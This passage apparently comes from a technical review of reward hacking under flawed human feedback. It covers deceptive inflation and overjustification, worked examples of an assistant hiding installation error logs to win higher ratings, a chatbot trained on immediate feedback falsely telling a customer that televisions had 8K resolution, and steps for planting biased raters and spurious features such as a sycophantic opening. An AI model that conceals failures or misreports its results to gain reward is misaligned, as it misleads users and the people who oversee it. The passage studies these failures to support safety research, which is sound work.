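The rater then compares attempts by the Bradley-Terry rule, with $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ in place of the true value. If each attempt always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, the reward model recovers $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, the proxy reward in this setting, up to an added constant. Training therefore maximises the policy's average observed value, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, instead of its average true value, $J$.

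The rater's belief about how the policy behaves may be wrong. Lang's team shows that if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ would equal $J$, however little the rater saw. A rater who knows that a policy blanks its log every time learns nothing from a blank log and can use the policy's real success rate as its estimate. The problem arises when training changes the policy but the rater's belief stays the same. A simulated rater with a fixed prompt probably has this weakness, but a person who has read a hundred blank logs may become suspicious.

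The rater can be wrong in two directions. For each attempt, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which the observed value exceeds the true value, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)).$$

Averaging $E^+$ and $E^-$ over a policy's attempts gives $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$, and $J_{\mathrm{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy.

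- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher observed value. The policy looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true value. The policy gives up real value to prove that it did well. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an advisor on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

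Neither definition requires an intention. "Deceptive" here means only that the policy systematically creates false beliefs because doing so raises its reward.

The theorem that connects these ideas takes a policy $\pi^*$ that is best by true value but not by observed value, and a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ that is best by observed value but not by true value. Relative to $\pi^*$, the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. By assumption $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}) > J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}) < J(\pi^*)$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

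$$\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}) > \bar{E}^+(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi^*).$$

For this to hold, the overestimation error must have gone up or the underestimation error must have gone down. A rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because the observed value is higher, and a fall in underestimation counts as overjustification because the true value is lower.

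The theorem also covers DPO, because the errors are already in the comparisons. It applies to policies that training has fully optimised, and it does not show how large the damage will be. A positive overestimation error alone does not show that anything went wrong. Lang's team constructs a case in which the best possible policy has one, so the error must be compared with that of a reference policy.

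### A worked example

Suppose an assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 1 to the user and failure 0. With ordinary logging, the rater sees whether the installation succeeded, so the true value and the observed value both average 0.5.

The assistant can also hide the error log, which leaves the log blank whether or not the installation worked. This lowers the true value to the user by 0.1, because later problems become harder to diagnose. The rater doesn't notice this loss and reads a blank log as a success with probability 0.8. The observed value is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, and the true value is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$.

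A hidden installation fails half the time. When it fails, its true value is $-0.1$ and the rater overestimates it by 0.9. When it succeeds, its true value is 0.9 and the rater underestimates it by 0.1.

| | Ordinary log | Hidden log |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Observed value | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average underestimation | 0 | 0.05 |

Hiding the log raises both the overestimation error and the observed value, so it is deceptive inflation. It is not overjustification, because it also raises the underestimation error.

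The incentive is hard to spot in individual comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this rater prefers a blank log to a visible failure about 69% of the time and a visible success to a blank log about 55% of the time. Both preferences look reasonable, but the gap of 0.3 in average observed value has the same effect as a planted bonus of 0.3, which raises a starting rate of 10% to 69% in the earlier table.

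The size of the user's loss doesn't affect this incentive, because the rater doesn't see it. Hiding raises the expected rating whenever the rater gives a blank log a higher chance of success than installations really have, which is 0.5 here. If the rater instead put the chance of success at 0.5 and subtracted the 0.1, a blank log would be rated 0.4 and hiding would no longer raise the expected rating.

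### When suspicion fails to help

Lang and colleagues analyse a similar case in which the assistant can discard error messages while success messages still appear. It first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes the concealment. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation.

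If an installation has a 50% chance of success, its true value is 3.5 with ordinary logging and 3.0 with errors discarded. But if the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a successful installation or a hidden failure, discarding errors has an observed value of 4.5. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Moderate suspicion isn't enough because a visible failure always counts against the assistant.

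Strong suspicion causes a different problem when the installation has only a 10% chance of success. The assistant should stop after the drivers, for a value of 1, but a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that choice at $-4.4$. Trying the installation with full logging has a true and observed value of $-2.5$, so the trained policy attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification.

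In another of their examples, training never selects the best policy, however suspicious the rater is. The assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can ask for a long log, which the user would rather not read. Quiet installation is the best choice, but if it succeeds, the log looks the same as if the assistant hadn't tried, and if it fails, the rater sees the failure. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the trained policy skips the installation if the rater's probability of reading silence as success is above 0.3, and installs with the long log if it is below 0.3.

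Lang's team checked these thresholds by training on comparisons from a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four settings. This confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence about real raters, because the simulated rater was built to follow the theory's assumptions.

They also tested whether a learning algorithm that knows the rater's belief can correct for it. In three of four cases it found the best policy where ordinary RLHF did not, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, so no number of comparisons can show which the user prefers. The researchers call this remaining uncertainty *ambiguity*. Because of it, even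 a perfect model of the rater may not make up for what the rater can't see.

The theory assumes that raters have beliefs about complete histories and calculate expected values from them, which people don't do in any complex task. It also leaves out cases where the policy directly reports its own results. This is a large omission for language models, whose raters often learn what happened from the model's own account.

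### Feedback before and after the outcome

A rater can read an entire conversation and still not know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that recommend products, restaurants or online courses. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each of three options, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, simulated the customers and raters, and the chatbots were smaller models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

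The researchers varied when the rater gave feedback. In one arm, the rater scored the service as soon as the conversation ended, which is how they understood commercial shopping assistants to work. In the partial hindsight arm, the simulated customer first made a decision and learned part of the result, such as whether the product met the requirement. The oracle hindsight arm revealed the full outcome.

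The true score came from the table, so it didn't depend on a judge's opinion. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored $-1$. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid \$500 when the cheapest suitable product cost \$400 scored 0.8.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell. In the main shopping experiment, the true score ended below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when neither did. With partial hindsight, satisfaction and the true score both rose, the true score ended above zero, and the chatbot said that no option had 8K resolution.

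Liang's team argues that a simulated outcome removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the simulator never sees the conversation. The chatbot then gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic, because the customer's optimism doesn't change the outcome that the rater sees. The incentive would return if the simulator read the chatbot's claims and treated them as facts. Even with hindsight, the rater can't account for harms that appear after the simulation ends.

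The feedback covered only shopping conversations, but its effects carried over to other tasks. On benchmarks for truthfulness and hallucination, the models trained on immediate feedback did worse than their starting model, and the models trained with hindsight did better than both. The researchers also report better results for hindsight training in an online study with people. Human raters can also be limited observers because they often have too little time to check an answer.

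### Judges denied the task material

A rater may also lack the instructions or sources that an answer should follow. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from their company, Hosho. They used 1,080 responses by two open models to instructions from IFEval, a benchmark with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A language-model judge reported problems in each response, and the model that had written the response revised it. The program then counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met.

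| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (original responses) | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the task instructions | 88% |
| Exact list of failures from the program | 90% |

Feedback from the judge that saw only the response led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as failures, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 68.3%.

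The models revised their work without any change to their weights, so the result doesn't show a policy learning to exploit a restricted view. The loss came from models acting on false complaints, and it shows how bad such feedback can be even before any optimisation.

The condition was also extreme, because the judge had not seen the task at all. In a follow-up on 300 responses, the judge saw the user's request with the checkable requirements removed, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. Asking for a revision without a report was an essential control. On a set of arithmetic problems, this cut correct answers from 88% to 69%, while revising with a report from a judge that saw only the solution cut them to 85%. On question answering, the two results were too close to tell apart. The claim that a report from a poorly informed judge is worse than no report therefore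 rests on the instruction-following task.

Most of the quantitative predictions from the team's theory failed. Of the 81 claims that the researchers wrote down in advance and then tested, 32 met their preset thresholds. Outsiders can't verify when the researchers wrote the claims because the records are private. The revision results are better supported than the theory because a program did the scoring and the loss also appeared with a judge from another developer.

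When the judge checked news summaries without the original article, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors, compared with 31% when it had the article. This is the opposite of the credulous rater's mistake in the installation example. In Lang's terms, the judge underestimates good work, so a policy trained on its scores might learn to add needless proof instead of hiding failures, though Kumar's team didn't train one.

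Using a better judge didn't make up for the missing document. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 assessed whether a document supported a claim. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, for which guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

### Building a limited-observation supervisor

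These results suggest the following steps for someone who wants to plant a restricted view.

1. Hide something that changes the true score and that the policy can influence. Removing a lot of text may have little effect. For Kumar and colleagues, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source, and a judge that saw only those sentences kept 98% of its ability to find errors. In another test, showing the judge 63% of the requirements gave almost the same gain from revision as showing all of them.

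2. Calculate the true score from the complete record, as Liang's team did from its table of product features, and save exactly what the rater saw for each output.

3. Before training, measure how the rater reads an ambiguous view. Show it clear successes, clear failures and blank cases, and see where the blank cases fall on its scale. If successes average 0.9, failures 0.1 and blank logs 0.74, the rater treats a blank log as a success with probability $(0.74 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.8$. This assumes that the score rises in proportion to the rater's confidence. Running the experiment with raters that read blank logs differently tests whether hiding starts where the theory predicts.

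4. Before training, score a hand-written honest policy and a hand-written concealing one, as in the cleaning-gridworld study. Concealment should clearly raise the observed value and lower the true value.

5. Decide whether the policy can tell when the rater has a full view. In the installation example, hiding gains 0.3 when the rater sees only the log and loses 0.1 when the rater sees everything. If the policy can't tell which attempts the rater will inspect fully, and the observed value is the reward, inspections must cover more than three quarters of attempts before hiding stops paying. If the policy can tell, it can hide only when the view is restricted, as the gridworld agents did.

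6. Train a matched arm in which the rater has the full view and nothing else differs. It takes the place of the arm with no planted bias. If the policy also conceals in this arm, the restricted view didn't cause the concealment.

7. Check that the rater in the full-view arm uses the extra material. On long-document summaries, Kumar's judge improved only from 0.689 to 0.700 in balanced accuracy when it received the source, so an arm like that would have a full view in name only. In the restricted arm, leave the material out without putting something else in its place. When Kumar's team gave the judge a source belonging to a different answer, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

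8. Report the overestimation and underestimation errors separately, alongside the true value and the rate of concealment. The average gap between observed and true value can be zero because the two errors cancel out. Also record how much effort the policy spends on proving its work, such as the length of its logs, since a policy that over-explains will show no concealment at all.

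## Scripted raters that err by rule or at random

A scripted rater can give the wrong label even though it has access to all the relevant information, unlike a limited-observation supervisor. A perfect scripted rater always picks the output with the higher true reward, so any departure from that rule is the planted error.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built from scripted raters that make mistakes. Earlier studies had tested their methods on perfect raters, which its authors considered unrealistic. The researchers trained agents to walk in two simulated bodies and to do two tasks with a robot arm, using the raters' labels on pairs of clips 25 or 50 steps long. They then measured how well each agent did on the true reward.

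### Five departures from a perfect rater

Let a clip $\sigma$ have $H$ steps with true rewards $r_1, \dots, r_H$, and let $R(\sigma)$ be their sum. The perfect rater prefers the clip with the higher $R$. Lee's team changed one part of this rule at a time.

1. Noisy choice. The rater prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\kappa (R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0))})$, which is the Bradley-Terry rule with a constant $\kappa$ for consistency. At $\kappa = 0$ the rater chooses at random, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches the perfect rater. The benchmark uses $\kappa = 1$. This rater then mislabels 38% of pairs that differ by 0.5 and under 1% of pairs that differ by 5, so its error rate depends on the scale of the rewards.
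2. Short-sightedness. The rater compares $\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t$ instead of $R$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
3. Skipped queries. The rater gives no label if $\max(R(\sigma^0), R(\sigma^1)) < \delta_{\mathrm{skip}}$, meaning that both clips are poor.
4. Ties. The rater gives each clip half the preference if $|R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0)| < \delta_{\mathrm{equal}}$.
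5. Flipped labels. The rater reverses the correct label with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Both thresholds are 10% of the agent's current average return, scaled to the length of a clip, so they rise as the agent improves. If an agent averages 500 points over 1,000 steps, a typical 50-step clip earns 25 points and both thresholds are 2.5.

A rater that skips comparisons or reports ties withholds information but adds nothing false. Noisy choices and flipped labels add wrong labels at random, while short-sightedness adds them by a fixed rule.

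### What each departure cost

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is the Christiano team's method with PPO as the learning algorithm. PEBBLE, which Lee and two of the same colleagues published that year, lets the agent explore before it receives any labels and rescores its past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments, especially with the robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-giving raters, but often did badly with the raters that chose noisily or flipped labels.

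On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged body, feedback with skips or ties even led to better results than perfect labels. One plausible reason is that a perfect rater must pick a winner even when the difference is small, and that label looks as certain as one for a large difference.

Lee's team presented these results as charts. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later reran PEBBLE with most of the same raters and reported the numbers in *RIME*. The table shows averages over five runs, with the number of labels in brackets. Walking tasks are scored out of 1,000, and robot-arm tasks by success rate.

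| Rater | Two-legged walking (500) | Four-legged walking (2,000) | Pressing a button (10,000) | Hammering (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipped queries | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 10% flipped | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| 20% flipped | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| 30% flipped | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

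Flipping one label in ten halved the score on four-legged walking but lowered it only slightly on the button task. Flipping one in five ruined performance on the button task. Hammering results varied so much between runs that small differences in them mean little.

RIME, which Cheng's team built on PEBBLE, filters the labels used to train the reward model. For each pair, it measures how surprising the recorded label is as $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to that label. It trains on labels whose surprise is below a moving threshold and ignores most of the others, but if $P$ is below 1 in 1,000, it trains on the reversed label. The threshold is loose at first because an untrained reward model gives many correct labels a low probability. During the exploration phase, RIME also trains the reward model to predict the bonus that agents get for reaching unfamiliar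 states, so that it doesn't start from random values.

With 20% of labels flipped, RIME succeeded on the button task 92% of the time, while PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time with the same number of labels. So the labels still contained enough information to teach the task, and PEBBLE failed because of how it used them. With 30% flipped and twice as many labels, RIME reached 80% and PEBBLE 22%. A simpler method that discards the most surprising labels, up to 30% of the total, reached 74%. That 30% limit happened to equal the true flip rate, which nobody knows for real raters.

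RIME failed on a running task when 40% of the labels were flipped, and on two-legged walking when 45% were, even with ten times as many labels.

### A reward model in place of the person

Scripted raters need a reward function that can be written down, and nobody has one for how helpful an answer is. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as the known function, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. The response with the higher gold score was always labeled as better, so the labels had no noise.

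For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. Larger proxy models and more labels both reduced the fall, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

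All the error in this set-up comes from the proxy's imperfect learning. Gao's team calls this the main limitation, since real raters also make mistakes. Coste and colleagues added such mistakes by reversing 25% of the labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

They chose 25% to match how often human annotators disagree. But if two raters each err independently with probability $\epsilon$, they disagree on $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ of pairs. A 25% disagreement rate therefore implies an error rate of about 15%, and raters who each err 25% of the time disagree on 37.5% of pairs. An experimenter who wants to imitate measured disagreement should first convert it to an error rate.

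With clean labels, Coste's team found over-optimisation hard to see under best-of-n sampling. Flipping 25% of the labels made it visible, as an earlier test in AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulated feedback, had also suggested. The researchers then trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

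$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(r_i).$$

With flipped labels, best-of-n still over-optimised against the plain average, but not against the other two scores. All three combinations improved the final gold score, by up to about 75% with flipped labels and 30% with clean ones, compared with a single model. With PPO, a KL penalty of only 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation against the two cautious scores. A single model needed a penalty of 0.2 and lost much of its performance as a result.

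In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with a different, 7-billion-parameter gold model. When 25% of the labels were wrong, PPO against a standard reward model became much less stable and over-optimised markedly. Their alternative makes the reward model compress each response into a short internal summary and penalises any information that does not help predict the label. Policies trained on this reward model kept improving on the gold score whether or not labels were flipped.

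### Random and systematic error

Random flips are less harmful in theory than they were in these experiments. Suppose a rater prefers response A to response B with probability $p$, and a program then flips each label with probability $\epsilon$. The recorded preference for A is

$$p' = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,p.$$

As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ is above 50% exactly when $p$ is, so with unlimited labels the better response in each pair still wins more often. But the gap in reward shrinks. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.25, a gap of 2 becomes 0.8, and no gap can exceed $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

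By contrast, if a rater has a fixed preference that adds 0.5 to responses with a favoured feature, more labels only make the reward model's estimate of that 0.5 more precise. Randomly flipping 25% of that rater's labels would lower the earlier multiplier of 148 (at $\beta = 0.1$) to about 12, so random noise can hide a planted bias by weakening it.

When labels are limited, random error also gives the policy something to exploit. Suppose $M$ comparisons each pair a response containing a semicolon with an equally good one without. By chance, one group will win slightly more often, and the typical gap in learned reward is about $2/\sqrt{M}$. For 100 comparisons this is 0.2, enough to multiply the odds of a semicolon, or of its absence, by about 7 at $\beta = 0.1$. For 10,000 comparisons it is 0.02. Randomly flipping labels shrinks the real gaps in reward but leaves these accidental ones about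 the same size, so the accidental gaps have more influence on the policy.

Once the reward model stops learning, its accidental errors no longer change, and they affect optimisation as a planted bonus would. Retraining on fresh labels would produce different accidental errors, but a planted preference would return each time.

The ensemble results fit this account. Coste's five reward models disagreed more when labels were flipped, and their disagreement grew about 2.5 times during PPO training on their average score. It grew by only about 20% when training penalised disagreement. We would expect chance errors to differ between models, but all five were trained on the same flipped labels, so they probably shared some errors.

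The account predicts the effect of the number of labels less well. Flipping labels with probability $\epsilon$ shrinks a preference's distance from 50% by a factor of $1 - 2\epsilon$, so when the comparison is close, each label gives roughly $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ as much information as a clean one. 20,000 labels with 20% flips should therefore be slightly better than 10,000 with 10% flips. But on the button task, PEBBLE reached 93% with the smaller, cleaner set and 26% with the larger one.

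RIME scored 647 on two-legged walking with 1,000 labels, 35% of them flipped, but only 555 with 10,000 labels, 40% of them flipped, although the second set should have been over four times as informative. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happens because a reward model trained on wrong labels misleads the agent early on and erases what it gained from exploring. In their set-up, the next clips to label also come from the agent's own behaviour, so a bad start probably leads to less useful comparisons.

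Gao's team gives a further reason to doubt that noise alone explains over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. A response with proxy score $s$ then has an average true score of

$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score. In this model, noise makes optimisation less efficient but never lowers the true score. In the experiments the gold score did fall, and the researchers think this happened mainly because optimisation produced responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Label noise can worsen the problem by leaving the proxy with a less accurate estimate of what makes an answer good, but clean labels don't prevent it.

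Defences against random error may not help against a planted preference. RIME discards labels that its reward model rates as unlikely. Once the model has learned a planted rule, it no longer rates labels that follow the rule as unlikely, and it may instead discard correct labels that contradict it. Five reward models trained on the same biased labels should all learn the bias, so penalising disagreement among them wouldn't remove it. The compression in *InfoRM* removes information that doesn't help predict the labels, but a planted preference does help predict them.

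The short-sighted rater is the only test of a fixed rule in these studies, and it is a weak one. It did little harm to PEBBLE except in two-legged walking, where PEBBLE scored 763 and RIME scored 952. A policy can exploit a systematic error when the error favours something the policy can produce more often. Here, a clip can start and end anywhere, so any moment of the agent's behaviour is about as likely to fall at the end of a clip as at the start, and the agent can't easily benefit by saving its good behaviour for the end.

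Human errors may fall between rule-based and random ones. When five students without robotics training labelled clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips, their choices differed from a hand-written reward nearly 40% of the time. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels, although it had failed on the running task when 40% of labels were flipped at random. The tasks differ, but this may also be because the students' disagreements with the hand-written reward were partly consistent and sometimes reflected better judgment.

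None of these studies compares random and systematic error at the same rate of wrong labels. An experimenter could run the biased rater first, count the pairs it labels differently from the clean reward, and flip the same number of labels at random in a second arm. A bonus of 0.5 can only reverse pairs whose clean scores differ by less than 0.5, so the random flips should also come from those pairs. Otherwise the random arm will contain worse mistakes. Both arms need several seeds with fresh labels. If the account above is right, the favoured feature will become more common in every run of the biased arm, while runs in the random arm will drift towards different features.

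## Planting a spurious feature in preference data

A feature is *spurious* when it helps predict which response won a comparison but doesn't make a response better. An emoji or a stock opening phrase becomes spurious if preferred responses contain it more often than rejected ones. Unlike the scripted raters' mistakes, this error can occur even when every label is correct.

Experimenters create the correlation in two ways. They can insert the feature after raters have chosen, mostly into the preferred responses. Or they can train the starting model so that its better responses tend to contain the feature, and have raters compare those responses on quality alone.

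### How large a bonus the correlation plants

An experiment that inserts the feature has five steps.

1. Choose a feature unrelated to quality, and check with matched pairs that the clean reward ignores it.
2. Insert it into one response of each pair, more often the preferred one.
3. Train the reward model on the altered pairs.
4. Measure the reward model's average preference for the feature on new matched pairs.
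5. Optimise a policy against the reward model, with a second arm in which the feature lands equally often on preferred and rejected responses.

The share chosen in step 2 sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the feature lands on the preferred response with probability $q$ and on the rejected one with probability $1-q$. Let $\Delta$ be the clean-reward gap between the response with the feature and its rival. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the response with the feature won:

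$$\frac{P(\text{won})}{P(\text{lost})} = e^{\Delta} \times \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The reward model therefore learns the clean gap plus a bonus of $\alpha = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A share $q$ of 62% plants a bonus of 0.5, and 80% plants 1.39. The formula doesn't include the number of pairs, so collecting more doesn't shrink the bonus. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar result, that a simplified policy still relies on a spurious feature even with unlimited data.

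If the experimenter decides separately for each response, inserting the feature into preferred ones with probability $p_w$ and rejected ones with probability $p_l$, the bonus is

$$\alpha = \log \frac{p_w\,(1-p_l)}{p_l\,(1-p_w)}.$$

With $p_l = 0$, no pair has the feature only in the rejected response, so the formula has no finite value and the bonus depends on how long the reward model trains. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used this design, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of preferred responses and no rejected ones. An experimenter who wants a bonus of known size has to put the feature into some rejected responses too.

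The formulas don't apply when the starting model's better responses also tend to have the feature and raters judge quality alone. The feature then adds no information once $\Delta$ is known, and a reward model that measured quality perfectly would give it no bonus. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly and can use the feature as a proxy for it. Only pairs that break the correlation between the feature and quality can correct this.

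### Testing the reward model before training a policy

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor test of whether a reward model has learned a spurious feature, because those comparisons usually carry the same correlation as the training data. In an example from *RRM*, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words if 80% of winning responses are longer. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that reward models in simulated control tasks predicted held-out preferences well, but policies trained on them did badly on the true reward.

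Matched pairs avoid the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also measured how often a reward model's choices on such pairs differed from people's. This comparison matters when the experimenter has only assumed that a feature is irrelevant, because people may have good reasons to like it.

A third test uses a policy's own responses. Liu's team sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model, and added the planted opening to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. A reward model that doesn't favour the opening should select responses with it about as often as the researchers added it, because they added it regardless of quality. The team found that a reward model trained with their correction was more robust to the opening than the standard one.

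### A sentence tied to correct answers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted the sentence "Yes, you are right." (This is not the Wang team that built a reward from two judges.) Each prompt contained a question and the user's guess, which was always correct. They put the sentence at the start of the preferred answer with 80% probability and at the start of the rejected answer with 20% probability. The bonus for the sentence is 1.39 if exactly one answer in each pair got it, and 2.77 if the two insertions were independent.

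The data set had only 1,727 examples, so the team added general conversations when fine-tuning the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They then trained a reward model and ran PPO. For each test prompt, they sampled 50 responses and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the sentence.

| Reward model | Prompts with the sentence in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7% |
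| Corrected across all responses | 62.6% |
| Corrected within preferred and rejected responses separately | 19.8% |

The correction penalises the reward model when responses with the sentence and responses without it receive different distributions of reward. When it is applied to all responses together, it also penalises a legitimate difference, because most answers with the sentence were the better ones. The separate version compares answers only within the preferred group or within the rejected group, which probably explains its larger effect. Both versions require the experimenter to know which feature is spurious.

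The measure exaggerates the improvement if the sentence's rate was similar on every prompt. A policy that uses the sentence in 99.85% of responses includes it in 50 responses in a row about 93% of the time, and one that uses it in 96.8% does so about 20% of the time. So the correction may have removed the sentence from most responses on many prompts, or from only a few responses on each prompt. The average bias rate would have shown which happened.

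The results also don't include a figure for the model before PPO. The researchers say it already tended to use the sentence by default because it had learned from the preferred answers, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% came from the reward model. Because the user's guess was always right, the experiment measured how far a stock sentence spread, not whether the model would agree with mistakes.

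In another test, the same team filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a chosen topic, and trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. With film reviews and the topic "comedy", the standard reward model had a tilt of 20.1 towards positive labels, where zero means no tilt. The separate correction cut the tilt to 8.0, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned comedy fell from 76% to 56%. The overall correction cut the tilt only to 12.4 but raised accuracy to 89%. On restaurant reviews, both corrections improved accuracy, and the separate one usually left the smaller tilt.

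### Answers tied to age, gender or location

Some features are easier to plant than others. A small experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to side with one group of users. Each prompt gave a fictional user's age, gender and location, and the user's opinion on a statement that was clearly true or false. In the age version, the training answers always agreed with young users and disagreed with old ones, regardless of who was right. Other versions did the same by gender or by hemisphere (eastern or western). The training used no comparisons or reward model, so the experiment tests whether a model picks up a planted correlation, not whether it exploits a reward.

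In the hardest test, young users, the favoured group, were always wrong and old users were always right. The original model agreed with young users 56% of the time and old users 100% of the time. After fine-tuning, it agreed with young users 93% of the time and never agreed with old users.

The fine-tuned models also answered less accurately when the prompt contained no opinion. The original model got 94% of these questions right. Accuracy fell by up to a factor of three after fine-tuning, with the largest drop in the gender version. The lowest accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing between true and false, so the models had probably not just forgotten the facts.

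For location, by contrast, agreement with the disfavoured hemisphere was near 50% both before and after fine-tuning. This may be because pretraining text contains many stereotypes about age and gender but few about hemispheres. Inferring a hemisphere from a place may also be harder than reading an age. Under either explanation, failing to plant one feature is weak evidence about whether another can be planted.

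### Pairs that weaken the correlation

*RRM* changes the training data without needing to know what the planted feature is. It pairs each response with responses to other prompts and labels the on-topic one as better. Some of the off-topic responses come from the preferred set and carry the planted opening, so the reward model now trains on pairs in which a response with the opening is rejected. The method also pairs two off-topic responses and labels them a tie. The added pairs enlarged the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

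When the experimenter knows the feature, ties can target it directly. A tie pairs two equally good responses that differ in the feature and labels either as the winner with equal probability. If $m$ is the learned reward gap between them, the average loss is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} + \log\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\right],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Its slope is $\frac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. Moya and colleagues therefore train first on ordinary pairs and then keep the ties with the largest gaps, which takes no knowledge of the model's gradients.

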